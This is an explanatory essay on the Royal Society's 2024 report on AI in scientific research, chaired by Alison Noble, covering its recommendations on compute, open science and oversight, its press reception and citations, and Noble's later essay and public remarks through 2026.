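# Reception and influence of the Royal Society's "Science in the age of AI" report, chaired by Alison Noble

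## What did the report say, and what was Noble's part in it?

The Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, advises policymakers, often by asking a group of experts to gather evidence and guide a report. One of these reports, *Science in the age of AI*, came out in May 2024. It covers the use of AI methods in scientific research ("AI for science") and the policies that support it. The Society set out to answer three questions, which were roughly how AI is changing the methods and nature of research, what the opportunities and risks are, and what governments, universities, companies and funders should do about it.

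Alison Noble chaired the working group. She is the Technikos Professor of Biomedical Engineering at the University of Oxford and works on medical image analysis, building software that finds and measures things in scans. Machine learning is now a standard tool in that field, so she came to the subject as someone who builds these systems. She is also a Vice President of the Society and its Foreign Secretary, a standing office responsible for the Society's international work. The author note to her 2026 essay *Thinking & Doing Science in the Age of AI* lists both offices alongside her chairmanship.

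It is hard to say how much of the text Noble wrote. According to the Royal Society's press release, *Opaque AI research tools could undermine trust and accuracy of scientific findings* (2024), the working group "led" the report. In the executive summary, the Society describes the group's role more loosely, as guiding a report based on the Society's own research activities. Members served as individuals, not on behalf of their employers, and declared any conflicts of interest to the Society. It seems fairest to attribute the findings to the Society, under Noble's chairmanship, and not to attribute particular sentences to her.

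The other eight members were Paul Beasly, Peter Dayan, Sabina Leonelli, Alistair Nolan, Philip Quinlan, Abigail Sellen, Rossi Setchi and Kelly Vere. They came from industry as well as universities and research institutes. *AI in research* (Chowdhury, 2024), a talk by the Society's head of policy for data and digital technologies, identifies Beasly as head of research and development at Siemens and Dayan as a director at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics. The report's findings include Siemens in a short list of companies with considerable influence across science and engineering, the kind of overlap that declarations of interest are meant to disclose.

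### The evidence

The Royal Society announced the project in February 2023 as *Disruptive technologies for research* (2023), with a report to follow in 2024. It planned to focus on where data-driven methods had succeeded, what had slowed their adoption and how to improve it. It also planned to consider reproducibility, risk, and virtual and augmented reality. By publication, the title referred to AI, and research integrity had become much more prominent.

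More than 100 researchers contributed to the report. The Society interviewed Fellows, held workshops on topics from large language models to immersive technologies, and commissioned a taxonomy of AI in science, a historical review and a survey of patents. It also carried out three case studies, on climate science, materials science and the diagnosis of rare diseases. These methods are good for learning what worries scientists but much weaker for learning how common a problem is. Neither the executive summary nor the recommendations contain an estimate of how many AI-based findings fail when others try to repeat them.

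Most of the report's statistics come from the patent survey. China accounts for about 62% of the patents on AI for science. Within Europe, the UK has the second largest share of AI patents in the life sciences, after Germany, with Oxford, Imperial College and Cambridge among the top UK filers. Patent counts are only a rough guide to who expects to make money from AI for science, and they are even less reliable for judging who is doing good science with it.

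### From opaque models to public trust

The Royal Society found that scientists were using AI in every field of science, technology, engineering and mathematics, especially in areas such as medicine, materials science and genetics. They use it because telescopes, satellites and other sensors produce more data than people can look through. Deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks on large numbers of examples) finds patterns in these data that older methods miss, but its results are hard to check.

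Many of these tools are black-box models, meaning their users cannot explain how they reach their outputs. The cause can be complexity, since a large neural network has millions or billions of adjustable numbers and nobody can tell from them why it produced a particular output. It can also be commercial secrecy, when the company that built the model does not share the training data, the code or the model itself. A scientist who uses a commercial chatbot to classify thousands of documents has both problems.

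Missing documentation is another problem. Reproducibility is the ability of other researchers to obtain the same result from the same methods, data and code. For AI-based work, this requires a good deal of material, including details of the computing environment the original team used, and researchers often publish too little of it. Even when they publish everything, a group that wants to repeat the work may lack the compute, meaning the processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, needed to train and run AI models. Unequal access to compute therefore prevents some scientists from using the best methods and from checking the work of those who can.

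Errors persist when outsiders cannot check results, and the Society points to published warnings that this is already happening. In a 2020 *Nature* article, Benjamin Haibe-Kains and colleagues objected that a Google Health team had not published enough code and detail for others to test its AI system for breast cancer screening. A 2023 article by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describes leakage, in which information from the test data gets into the training data and makes a model look better than it is. If doctors or officials act on unreliable results, people outside science are harmed and the public has less reason to trust scientists.

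Most of this holds up, but the Society conflates being unable to explain a model with being unable to replicate its results. A researcher can rerun an opaque model and get the same answer without knowing why the model gives it, so a lack of explanation does not by itself prevent replication. Publishing all of a model's code and data ends the secrecy, but the model may still be too complex to understand. Open science therefore helps with secrecy and poor records, but to deal with complexity, researchers need methods of explaining what a model does, or the judgement to use a simpler one.

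Career pressures make that judgement harder to exercise. The Society worries that scientists are being pushed to be "good at AI" rather than "good at science". For example, a grant applicant might propose a neural network for a question that an ordinary statistical test would answer, because reviewers like neural networks. Funders may also put the use of AI ahead of rigour, while careful documentation and work across disciplines earn little credit towards promotion. The Society is right to say only that changing incentives "may be increasing pressure" on researchers, because workshops can raise this suspicion, but confirming it would take data on grants and careers.

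### The four recommendations

The Royal Society wants governments, research funders and AI developers to improve access to essential AI infrastructure. It cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example of what access makes possible. Institutions and companies that own high-performance computers could share them. Those that hold sensitive data, such as patient records, could give researchers access through trusted research environments, secure systems where approved users analyse data without taking a copy away. The Society also wants funders to support ways to monitor and limit the environmental impact of this computing.

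The phrase "CERN for AI" belongs to this recommendation. CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva where European states jointly fund machines that none of them would build alone. A CERN for AI would be a similar facility for AI research, shared across institutions or countries. The Society cites a 2023 interim report from the United Nations and mentions regional hubs "akin to a CERN for AI" among existing proposals, but it leaves the idea out of its list of actions. The idea became a call for investment only in the press release.

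Scientists need to be able to use AI tools as well as access them, so the Society also asks funders and AI developers to prioritise accessibility and usability when they build these tools. Training should enable scientists to recognise when they need a specialist on the team, or when a complex and opaque technique would undermine their results. Universities and training centres could set up courses in AI and data literacy for each field, and funders and developers could pay for research on explainable AI to address the problem of complexity. Oddly, most of these actions fall to universities, training centres and journals, although the recommendation is not addressed to any of them.

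On open science, the practice of making data, code, methods and results available for others to check and reuse, the Society addresses research funders and scientific communities. Funders could ask for a reproducibility checklist with each grant application. Universities and journals could give credit for released datasets and for reports of experiments that failed. The boldest idea in the whole document sits at the end of this list. Policymakers could consider ways to deter closed ecosystems in AI for science, for example by "mandating the responsible release of benchmarks, training data, and methodologies" from research that industry leads. (Benchmarks are the standard tests on which developers compare models.)

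Such a mandate would go well beyond the voluntary habits that the Society encourages in the rest of the list, and companies would have commercial reasons to resist it. Much depends on what "responsible" means. The Society approves of graded openness, in which developers release models and data with guidance and guardrails against credible risks, but it concedes that researchers still need to work out how openness and safety interact. A company could cite that uncertainty as a reason to release very little.

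The last recommendation, on ethics and oversight, asks "scientific communities" to build the capacity to oversee the AI systems that scientists use. This is the vaguest addressee in the recommendations, since scientific communities have no office or budget. The Society's concerns include biased data, data poisoning (deliberately corrupting a model's training data) and the malicious reuse of models. Funders and institutions could pay for taxonomies of the risks specific to each field, above all in sensitive areas such as chemistry and biology, where a model that helps design a medicine might also help design a poison. They could also train scientists in red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave before its release. Red teaming a commercial model requires the company's cooperation, or at least access to the model, so oversight depends in part on the openness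 that the Society asks for under open science.

### What the group left out

The Royal Society acknowledges that the report is not comprehensive. It does not cover "the provision of high-performance computing infrastructure" or artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. It also gives no detailed breakdown of the new skills that universities and industry will need, a subject the Society left partly to two other programmes, Mathematical Futures and Science 2040.

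That last exclusion is hard to reconcile with the first recommendation, which is about access to compute. The Society may be asking only that owners share their existing machines, leaving others to decide how many new ones to build. But a CERN for AI would need new machines, and sharing is of limited help when there are too few. The Society's questions for future research include how scientists can best use different kinds of computing hardware, but not how much they need. The recommendation also doesn't specify what a government should buy, or for whom.

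The wording is similarly flexible elsewhere. The Royal Society introduces its lists of actions with "may include" under three of the recommendations and "can include" under the fourth, and it specifies no sums of money or deadlines. This is normal for an academy, which has no power over the bodies it advises and wants a text that all of them can accept. It also makes the report's influence hard to trace, because a government that buys a supercomputer for researchers, or a funder that starts an AI training course, has acted in line with the recommendations whether or not anyone there has read them.

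### A sharper voice in the historical review

The historical review, which shares the report's title, the Royal Society's *Science in the age of AI* (2023), is much blunter. Jonnie Penn, a historian of computing at Cambridge and Harvard, wrote it for the project. He tells policymakers to "champion public science, reject AI's role in the privatization of science" and to "beware predatory infrastructure". The second phrase comes from the researcher Seda Gürses, who uses it to describe how large technology companies talk up AI to draw universities and smaller firms into software they must keep paying for. Penn argues that choices about infrastructure last, and gives the example of the millennium bug, in which programmers' decisions from the 1960s caused trouble for institutions four decades later. He also wants regulators to act before harm occurs, through licensing agencies that require firms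 to show their AI is secure, accurate and non-discriminatory before anyone deploys it.

Some of Penn's criticisms appear in milder form in the report. Penn warns against science relying entirely on AI, while the working group worries about the neglect of conventional methods. Penn also accuses big technology companies of abusing the term "open source", citing Meta's use of it for its LLaMA-2 model, which was rejected by the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the definition. The Society writes of "closed ecosystems" and the "limited transparency of commercial models" without naming the companies responsible. None of the report's four recommendations mentions licensing.

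The Society's main objection to commercial AI is that outsiders cannot inspect it, and disclosure would go a long way towards fixing that. Penn objects to researchers depending on private companies at all. In his view, a university that rents its models and computing power from a company is vulnerable even if the company publishes everything, because the company still sets the price and decides what to build next. On that view, the Society may make matters worse by inviting "industry partners" to share their computing power with researchers, since every scientist who accepts becomes a little more reliant on those firms.

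## How did the press and scientific bodies receive the report?

The Royal Society issued a press release with the report on 28 May 2024, and most of the news coverage that is easy to find today follows it closely. The Society opened the release by warning that relying too much on "opaque" AI systems could make scientific findings less reliable and less useful for solving real problems. Further down, it acknowledged that opaque models still produce useful insights and that AI is already changing drug discovery and climate modelling. In the report's foreword, the Society instead asks for a "balanced approach" to the opportunities and risks, a phrase missing from the release. Neither version misrepresents the report, but the release's headline mentions only the risks.

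The Society also reordered its recommendations for the press release and reduced them from four to three. The report's first recommendation is on access to infrastructure, but the release starts with open science, which it merges with ethics. The biggest change concerns the CERN for AI, which the report mentions only in passing. According to the release, the report recommends investing in "'CERN-style' regional and cross-sector AI infrastructure" so that every discipline can get computing power and data and researchers outside industry can stay competitive.

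In its press release, the Society asked less of AI companies than it had in the report, and more of whoever pays for infrastructure. The report raises the possibility of "mandating" the release of training data from industry-led research, whereas the press release suggests "agreements" to make training data available to researchers. There may be no strategy behind these differences. A press officer needs something readers can picture, and a CERN is easier to picture than "essential AI infrastructures".

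Noble compared an AI system to "a scientific peer" whose insights can be valuable but whose claims other scientists should be able to check, and she said that current AI studies do not always make this possible. The comparison is good, but it supports a complaint about unpublished data and methods more than the headline's complaint about opacity. Scientists cannot explain how a colleague's brain came up with an idea either, but they can look at the data or repeat the experiment. If anything, the checks on a model should be stricter than those on a colleague, because a model has no reputation to lose. Noble also asked for AI systems that are "as open as possible", while noting that researchers in her own field, healthcare, have always had to balance openness against confidentiality.

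Peter Dayan, a member of the working group, spoke mostly about getting AI tools to more scientists, although his remarks appeared under a headline about how opaque the tools are. He compared machine learning to earlier disruptive methods, from the microscope to the computer, and said that cost, availability and skills can limit how widely scientists adopt such methods. He said the recommendations are about bringing together good data, processing power and skilled researchers in a "suitably equitable manner". He also thought the UK was well placed because it produces so much high-quality data, for example through UK Biobank, a long-running study of volunteers' health.

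### News coverage

Emma Woollacott's article for the technology news site ITPro, *AI risks harming scientific research, study warns*, led with the risk, as the Society had. It reused the main quotations from Noble and Dayan but left out Noble's comments on healthcare and Dayan's on British data. Woollacott also drew on the report's executive summary to add points that weren't in the release. These were the environmental impact of large computers, the lack of collaboration between AI specialists and other scientists, and the worry about researchers being "good at AI" rather than "good at science". She quoted nobody outside the working group, so the article contains no independent view of the report's quality.

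ITPro's article lost some of the Society's caution. The Society wrote that changing incentives "may be increasing pressure" on researchers to use advanced AI, but ITPro wrote that they "are pushing" researchers to do so. The Society warned about overdependence on opaque systems, while ITPro's headline is about AI in general. Small changes like these are common when journalists shorten careful sentences, but both make the report sound more hostile to AI than it is.

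Research Professional News, which covers research policy and funding, opened with a balanced view, saying that science should "celebrate the potential" of AI while "not losing sight" of the challenges. It mentioned gains in efficiency, accuracy and creativity before any danger. This language comes from the report itself, so the journalist had read beyond the press release. The two outlets therefore gave their readers quite different first impressions of the same document, and the Society's own words supported both.

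Other outlets just rewrote the press release. Knowledgespeak's *Opaque AI tools threaten trustworthiness of scientific findings, says Royal Society report*, a digest for the publishing trade, ends with a link to the release instead of the report. MENews247's *Royal Society Warns Of Opaque AI Research Tools Risks* (2024) gave readers in the Middle East much the same material. Both outlets, like ITPro, told readers that the report recommends CERN-style infrastructure. People who remember the report as a call for a CERN for AI may well have got that idea from the release or a story based on it.

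The Society said that about 74% of all AI patent filings had occurred in the previous five years, according to a review of filings up to 2021. Knowledgespeak left out the cut-off date and wrote "within the past five years", which a reader in 2024 would take to include the boom that followed ChatGPT, even though ChatGPT was released after the period the review covered.

Another doubtful figure came from the Society's press release, which credits the UK with 14.7% of "the AI life sciences market". ITPro and Knowledgespeak both repeated it. The executive summary gives no UK market share. It ranks the UK second in Europe for AI patents in the life sciences, so the 14.7% may be a share of patents, which would be weak evidence of sales.

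Searches found no coverage of the report in *Nature*, *Times Higher Education*, *Physics World*, *Chemistry World* or national newspapers, and no comment on it from the Science Media Centre, which supplies journalists with expert reactions. *Science* was not searched for by name. The searches could also easily have missed broadcasts, print editions and articles behind paywalls, so the national press may still have covered the report.

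### Notices from research bodies

Several organisations publicised the report without assessing it. Inist, a French research-information service, posted a few lines of the Royal Society's own description, and the Living Library, a website that collects policy research, reproduced a longer passage by the Royal Society.

Clifford Lynch, then director of the Coalition for Networked Information, a US organisation concerned with the use of digital information in research and education, sent a slightly fuller notice to its mailing list on the day the report came out. In *UK Royal Society Report on Science and AI*, Lynch (2024) noted "considerable overlap" with work by the US National Academies and the White House's science advisers, but wrote that the British report "seems wider ranging" and puts a bit more emphasis on generative AI. This is a brief first impression of a long document, but it is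 one of the few early comments to compare the report with anything else. Because of the overlap, a government that later adopted one of the shared ideas could have found it in any of several documents.

In October 2024 the UK Research Integrity Office, which advises universities and researchers on good research practice, hosted a talk on the report by Areeq Chowdhury of the Royal Society. Because the speaker came from the Society, the talk is evidence of the office's interest in the report, not of an independent judgement. Chowdhury suited the talk to his hosts, showing one quotation that described the reproducibility crisis as a threat to the future of science and another complaining that everybody wants the "sparkly fountain" while few people think about the "boring plumbing system" underneath. He also described the evidence more fully than the executive summary does, citing more than 30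 interviews, five roundtables and two workshops on AI safety. The text of his slides lists the four recommendations much as they stand in the report and does not mention the CERN for AI.

### Citations

Google DeepMind's long essay on AI and scientific discovery, *A new golden age of discovery* (Griffin, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), cites the report in its introduction. It lists the Royal Society with the US Department of Energy, the European Commission and the US National Academies as bodies that have "recently recognised the AI for Science opportunity", then observes that no country yet has a comprehensive strategy for it. The essay uses the report only to show that respectable institutions take the subject seriously, and the citation does not mention the Society's worries about secretive commercial models.

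Elsewhere in the essay, Griffin and colleagues discuss some of the same problems as the report without referring to the Society. They attribute the quality of the data behind AlphaFold partly to journals, which require researchers to deposit protein structures in a public database before publishing. The Society suggests that journals and universities reward researchers for sharing data. AlphaFold's history suggests that a requirement may work better than a reward, at least in a field with a well-run database and an agreed format.

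The essay also identifies a drawback to the Society's boldest proposal, which includes the mandatory release of benchmarks. Publishing a benchmark lets other scientists criticise and improve it, but the questions can then leak into the training data of later models, making their scores much less meaningful. Griffin and colleagues see no perfect solution and recommend releasing new public benchmarks regularly. They also point out that decades of data from publicly funded fusion experiments remain unreleased, so companies are not the only ones keeping useful data closed. A company has an interest in making that last point, and Griffin and colleagues acknowledge that the essay reflects the perspective of a private laboratory.

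Academic papers have also cited the report. *AI Thinking* (2024), which proposes a framework for how people use AI in practice, includes the Society's project page in its references. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study by Manso, Fu and Thompson, cites the report among its sources for the view that AI is becoming a general scientific method and may come to dominate analysis across science. The report seems closer to the other view described in the study, that AI has substantial advantages that depend on the context. The Society did find AI in every field, but it also worried about the neglect of conventional methods.

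The study by Manso and colleagues, which cites the report, collected 2,507 head-to-head comparisons between AI and older methods from papers published between 2000 and early 2025 in 27 disciplines. When AI replaced traditional statistics, which they define to include standard machine-learning tools such as random forests, it gave better results but needed more computing in 59.6% of cases. In 23.6% it gave worse results and needed more computing, a proportion that has barely changed since 2016. In one example, a neural network replaced a statistical method for predicting the heat given off by spent nuclear fuel. The average error rose from 4.28 to 5.56, and training took about 32 times as long.

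The Society lacked this kind of evidence when it suggested that researchers might be choosing AI over simpler methods that would serve them better. The evidence doesn't settle the matter, because it comes from studies that tested both methods, where researchers could see when AI did worse. The Society is concerned about scientists who never make the comparison. But if AI is both less accurate and more costly than statistical methods in almost a quarter of published tests between them, skipping the comparison is a real risk.

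### Criticism

A single search found no published criticism of the report, though it may have missed some. The most visible recent pressure on the Society over AI concerns its position on AI in general, not this report on research methods. *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that 42 of the Society's Fellows and Foreign Members signed an open letter to its president, Paul Nurse, on 16 September 2026, expressing "extreme concern" about the pace of AI development. Almost 200 researchers had signed by the next day. Mathematicians want the Society to declare an emergency over the threat AI poses to humanity.

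A reviewer could still call the report too cautious, too general or weak on compute. The first criticism fits the press release better than the report, because two of the report's four recommendations are about giving more scientists access to AI and making it easier to use. The criticism is more justified for the report's view of generative AI. The Royal Society expected these tools to speed up "routine scientific tasks" such as handling unstructured data and translating articles, along with some harder coding problems. That was reasonable given the evidence in 2023, but it is much too modest now.

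The report's recommended actions are loosely worded, but several point to tools that already exist. The Royal Society refers funders to a machine-learning reproducibility checklist from McGill University and to TRIPOD-AI, a reporting guideline for studies that use AI to predict diagnoses or the course of a disease. A funder could start asking for either one without waiting for more research. But the Society mentions them only in examples and footnotes, where a busy official will probably miss them.

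The complaint about compute is the fairest. The Society chose not to cover the provision of high-performance computing, and its description of unequal access relies on a 2022 review by the consultancy Technopolis and the Alan Turing Institute. However, a single estimate of what scientists need would not have helped much. In the comparisons for which Manso and colleagues had figures, AI used about ten times as much computing as traditional statistics on average, but about one six-hundredth as much as scientific computing, which includes physical simulations. A climate modeller who adopts AI may therefore need less computing power, while a biologist who uses it to replace a simple statistical model may need much more.

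The Cambridge computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy (2026), in *AI, science and the UK–EU relationship at the Royal Society*, questions whether access has to mean hardware. His notes are from a meeting between the Society and the European Commission that Noble co-chaired. His own group runs a computationally demanding model once on remote-sensing data and publishes the output, so that other scientists can use it without needing "a giant set of GPUs". This works where many people want the same output, as with maps of the Earth's surface. It would be less help to someone with an unusual question or with patient records that cannot leave a hospital.

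The discussion at that meeting engaged more closely with the report's concerns than most of the citations do, although Madhavapeddy does not present it as a response to the report. Following the meeting's rules, he names only the chairs, and only for their opening remarks. Participants said that AI had moved too fast for much replication, that most laboratories cannot afford the processors and training data it requires, and that scientists rarely build careers on repeating other people's work. One suggestion was that learned societies could run long-term replication programmes. The report recommends nothing like this, though the job would fall to bodies such as the Royal Society.

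## What has Noble said and done about AI in science since?

Since May 2024 Noble has mostly promoted the report abroad, which fits her other job as joint Foreign Secretary of the Royal Society. The Society had confirmed her and Mark Walport in that role the year before (Royal Society, 2023). She has also published her own essay, which is a better guide to her views than a report written with eight other people and the Society's staff.

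### Paris and London, June 2024

Nine days after the report came out, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, held an afternoon event on open science and AI at its Paris headquarters. The programme, *Open Science & AI* (UNESCO, 2024), lists Noble as a panel member and as the speaker for a 15-minute keynote. Her colleague Areeq Chowdhury was to present the report. UNESCO warned on the event's web page that researchers may feel pressure to be "good at AI" rather than "good at science", which is almost the same wording as the Royal Society's. UNESCO either borrowed the sentence or received it from the Society's staff.

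Noble told the audience that incomplete or unrepresentative data can produce misleading results, which could cause harm in fields such as medicine, and that a lack of transparency makes those results harder to reproduce. According to UNESCO's *Making AI more open could accelerate research and tech transfer* (2024), she asked for incentives for open science and for models that use less energy. She also suggested that collaboration between public and private researchers could improve the quality of the work.

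Denisse Albornoz, a policy adviser at the Society, was warier of companies. She said that private firms could end up setting the research agenda and that scientists could come to depend on those firms' infrastructure. Jonnie Penn makes a similar complaint in the historical review. The two positions are compatible if scientists can leave a partnership with their data and methods intact, but UNESCO's account of the event doesn't cover how to ensure this. UNESCO planned to prepare a practical factsheet with the Society after the event.

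The following week, on 11 and 12 June, the Royal Society and the US National Academy of Sciences held a forum in London under the same title as the report. Noble chaired it with William Press, the American academy's treasurer. The National Academy of Sciences' official summary, *An inflection point for scientific research*, says the organisers wanted observations and ideas from the meeting, not recommendations.

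One session paired the Society's report with *Supercharging Research*, by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Maria Zuber, a geophysicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the council's co-chair, introduced the American report, and the mathematician Terence Tao went through its themes. Noble then presented the Society's report.

The two groups agreed on most of the problems. Both worried about opaque models, results that others cannot replicate and computing's energy use, and both wanted more researchers to have access to AI. They differed more in mood. Tao began with the time scientists gain for strategy and harder decisions when AI takes over routine work such as data processing. Noble first warned that researchers are putting AI skills first, often at the expense of traditional expertise. She also asked for more recognition for data curators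 and information managers, whose work AI depends on.

The biggest difference is their audience. The American advisers wrote mainly for the president and federal agencies, in response to an executive order from President Biden, so they could make specific requests, such as easier access to federal datasets and wider use of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a pilot scheme led by the National Science Foundation. The Society addressed governments, funders, universities, journals and companies, which made it harder for a British official than for an American one to tell which proposals were hers to carry out. But writing for a narrower audience was also risky, because Biden left office seven months later.

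Some other speakers went further than either report. Mark Kelson, a health statistician at the University of Exeter, proposed random checks, modelled on a system at the Sainsbury Laboratory in Cambridge, of papers and preprints from the previous three months. The checks would cover whether the data and code are open and the methods properly documented. They would be stricter than the reproducibility checklists in the Society's report because someone other than the author would do the checking.

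### The *Dædalus* essay

Noble wrote *Thinking & Doing Science in the Age of AI* for the Winter/Spring 2026 issue of *Dædalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. She draws on nearly thirty years in medical image analysis and asks whether scientists should worry that AI will replace human thinking or embrace it and adapt. Her answer is "probably a bit of both". She returns to the report's themes of reproducibility, access to data, training and work across disciplines. Most of what she adds concerns how scientists behave when they have an AI system to rely on.

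Noble's best new argument is that opaque models make it easier for the scientists who use them to accept a wrong answer, particularly one that matches their hypothesis. The Society had objected to these models mainly because outsiders cannot check them. Suppose a team expects a certain texture in a scan to indicate disease, and a neural network trained on scans from two hospitals seems to confirm it. If most of the sick patients came from one hospital, the network may only have learned to recognise that hospital's scanner. A simple model with five named measurements might reveal the mistake, but nobody can see it in the network, and the team has little reason to look because it got the result it wanted.

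This is a stronger argument against opacity than the replication one, because a rerun would only repeat the mistake. Noble gives no figures on how often such mistakes happen, but it's plausible that they could happen without anyone hiding anything.

As a remedy, she proposes that researchers analyse bias, accuracy, safety and explainability, which she abbreviates to BASE. Journals and conferences typically ask only for accuracy and sometimes explainability, and she is surprised that so few insist on more. Peer reviewers cannot rerun the models, so they have to trust the authors' description of what they did. She wants wider use of reporting checklists such as CLAIM, for AI in medical imaging, and REFORMS, for any science based on machine learning.

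Journals could adopt this checklist tomorrow, but it would help less than it seems to. It gives reviewers a more detailed account of what researchers say they did, but reviewers still have to trust that account. Some of the checks also need information that nobody recorded. At the London forum, Xiaoxuan Liu, a clinician scientist at the University of Birmingham, said that less than 5% of skin cancer datasets report skin colour. Researchers who use the other datasets cannot test whether a model works equally well on dark and light skin, even if a journal requires it.

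Noble is more specific about data than the Society was. She calls getting approval to share and access data "currently one of the greatest barriers" for many researchers. A transatlantic medical project may have to satisfy both European data protection law and American health privacy rules. Hospitals are also increasingly letting partners analyse data where they are held, instead of sending out copies. The Society recommended secure environments of this kind. Noble adds that running them costs money, and that the fees favour industry and well-funded groups over early-career researchers. Unless funders cover the fees, a policy meant to widen access can therefore exclude some researchers.

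She also discusses federated learning, a way for several hospitals to train one model without pooling their records. A central computer sends each hospital a copy of the model. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients' records and returns only the updated parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. The central computer combines the updates into a new shared model. Researchers used federated learning during the COVID-19 pandemic, but Noble knows of few other real examples. The theory is hard when there are only a few hospitals with very different data, and each hospital needs enough computing power to train its copy.

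In the essay, Noble thinks a scientist who uses AI no longer needs to know how to program a deep-learning model from scratch, because so many models are openly available. They do need to understand how people design, build and test such models, and to know how to evaluate one and challenge its output. She doesn't think every scientist needs every skill, and she thinks universities could learn from companies, which put computer scientists, data managers, subject experts and social scientists on one team. According to the Royal Society's *Professor Alison Noble CBE FREng FRS*, she has a longstanding interest in commercialising academic research, which may partly explain why she is more comfortable with corporate partners than Penn or Albornoz.

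Noble writes that journal peer review is well acknowledged to be "broken" in many disciplines, because there are more papers than people to review them. She also writes that language models mean the end of literature reviews "as we know them today", and that human jobs "will undoubtedly disappear" where AI fully automates a process, such as running a laboratory.

Noble ends the essay by discussing critical thinking. She cites a 2025 study by Michael Gerlich, *AI Tools in Society*, which found a significant negative correlation between frequent use of AI tools and critical thinking. She describes the finding correctly, but then warns that scientists "risk losing the habit of thinking", which assumes that AI use weakens critical thinking. The correlation can't show this, because people who dislike hard thinking may turn to AI more often, or something else, such as age or education, may affect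 both. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign people to use AI or do without it, and test their critical thinking before and after.

She concludes that AI can help do science, but the thinking must remain a human responsibility. That rule is reasonable even if Gerlich's correlation has another cause, because somebody has to answer for a scientific claim. But doing and thinking are hard to separate. For example, choosing which outliers to drop from a dataset looks routine but can decide the result.

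Noble's essay leaves out much of the report. She mentions compute only as a cost, and does not mention a CERN for AI or the energy that models use. She also says almost nothing about companies that keep their models secret, which was half of the Society's explanation for black boxes. She is writing for scientists, so it makes sense that she concentrates on what they can change themselves. But a scientist who follows all her advice on evaluation will still be unable to evaluate a model fully if the company that made it won't reveal what it was trained on.

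### Two meetings in spring 2026

Anil Madhavapeddy's notes of April 2026, *AI, science and the UK–EU relationship at the Royal Society*, also record the opening remarks at that meeting by Noble and her co-chair, Maria Cristina Russo, a deputy director-general at the European Commission. Noble said that people still mean very different things by "AI" in science, from reproducibility to the training of young researchers. She again stressed human judgement, and called AI in science a form of "team science" because it needs so much infrastructure and data.

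Russo presented RAISE (Resourcing AI for Science in Europe), the Commission's programme for carrying out its strategy for AI in science. It covers infrastructure, data, funding and talent. The strategy includes a "CERN for AI" made up of several physical institutes. The EU is also planning five "gigafactories", very large AI computing centres, supported by a €20 billion investment facility. The Commission has set aside €600 million from Horizon, its research funding programme, so that scientists as well as companies can use the gigafactories.

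This looks a lot like what the Society asked for in its 2024 press release, but Madhavapeddy does not credit the report with any of it. The shared phrase "CERN for AI" is weak evidence of influence, because the Society had listed the idea among existing proposals.

The discussion also raised doubts about one of Noble's hopes, federated learning. Participants agreed that health data are a special case because they are difficult to move across borders. Federated learning sends the computation to the data instead, but this is very expensive. Participants thought the problem needed original research, so federated learning is unlikely to help many medical projects soon.

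On 26 May 2026 Noble appeared at a Nobel Prize Dialogue at the Royal Society with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Paul Nurse, the Society's president. Adam Smith of Nobel Prize Outreach interviewed her about the report, which the organisers' page, the Nobel Prize's *The Future of Science With AI* (2026), lists as part of the programme. An unofficial transcript, *AI and science with Demis Hassabis* (2026), includes her answers, though its wording may not be exact. The summary above the transcript wrongly names Hassabis as the report's chair, although the website describes the summary as checked against the transcript.

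Noble said the project began when the Society's policy staff wanted to study a technology that was disrupting science. She told them not to come back and say AI, but the scientists they asked named AI. This helps explain why the Society first announced the project under the broader name of disruptive technologies.

Smith asked Noble whether the report had had the impact she hoped for. Noble said it had, in the sense that a report is meant to start the next conversations, and that it had given the Society something to engage people with at home and abroad. The events in Paris and London are enough to meet that modest standard. She did not name a policy that had changed. She said access to compute had advanced in the UK, but did not claim credit for it.

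Noble acknowledged that the report mentions agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out long tasks on their own, but doesn't really discuss it, because such systems were not common two years earlier. She believed the Society had no plan for another report of that size, though it might look at agents, or at how AI systems reason and handle uncertainty. On her travels, she had found that Europeans tend to start from responsible use, while people in India and China expressed more excitement and fewer concerns. At the AI summit in India, though, she did hear the concern that language models built on Western data work poorly in Indian languages.

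When Hassabis said he would like more time to understand the systems his company builds, Noble replied that academia does not reward people for slowing down, and that researchers who aren't first don't get published. In the essay, she had asked scientists not to let the desire to be first crowd out critical thinking. Her reply in May puts more of the responsibility on journals and employers, which seems right, since a young researcher who slows down alone may lose their job.

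Nurse and Hassabis both hoped that AI would free scientists to be creative. Nurse wanted robots to move small volumes of liquid, which he said takes up most of the time in a biology laboratory. Smith objected that this can be a good time to think about experiments, and Nurse recalled having time to think at the microscope in the 1970s. This small exchange is awkward for Noble's division of labour, because if scientists do some of their thinking during dull work, handing over only that work could still leave them thinking less.

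### General models and the autumn of 2026

Events have already tested one prediction in Noble's essay. She wrote that the tools "we will increasingly see" in science "for the foreseeable future" are assistive, narrow systems, each built on one field's data. She knew of attempts to automate the whole process of discovery, but treated them as early ideas and demonstrations.

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each used AI to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption in theoretical computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false switches can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three switches. Trying every setting takes about 2^*n* steps. Faster methods existed, but the hypothesis was that the exponent must grow in proportion to *n*. The new algorithms show that it can grow more slowly. In *A 2^o(n) Time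 Algorithm for 3-SAT*, Anthropic reported that an internal version of Claude, its general-purpose language model, found the core of the paper's algorithm with no human input.

This was neither narrow nor assistive. Noble predicted only that narrow tools would become more common, not that they would dominate, and that may still be true in hospitals and laboratories, where a model needs specialised data. But "for the foreseeable future" suggested that general systems would stay at the margins of research, and in mathematics they left them within a year. There were signs of this in other fields too. At the Nobel event in May, Smith mentioned a new *Nature* paper from Google DeepMind in which AI had made hypotheses and conducted experiments.

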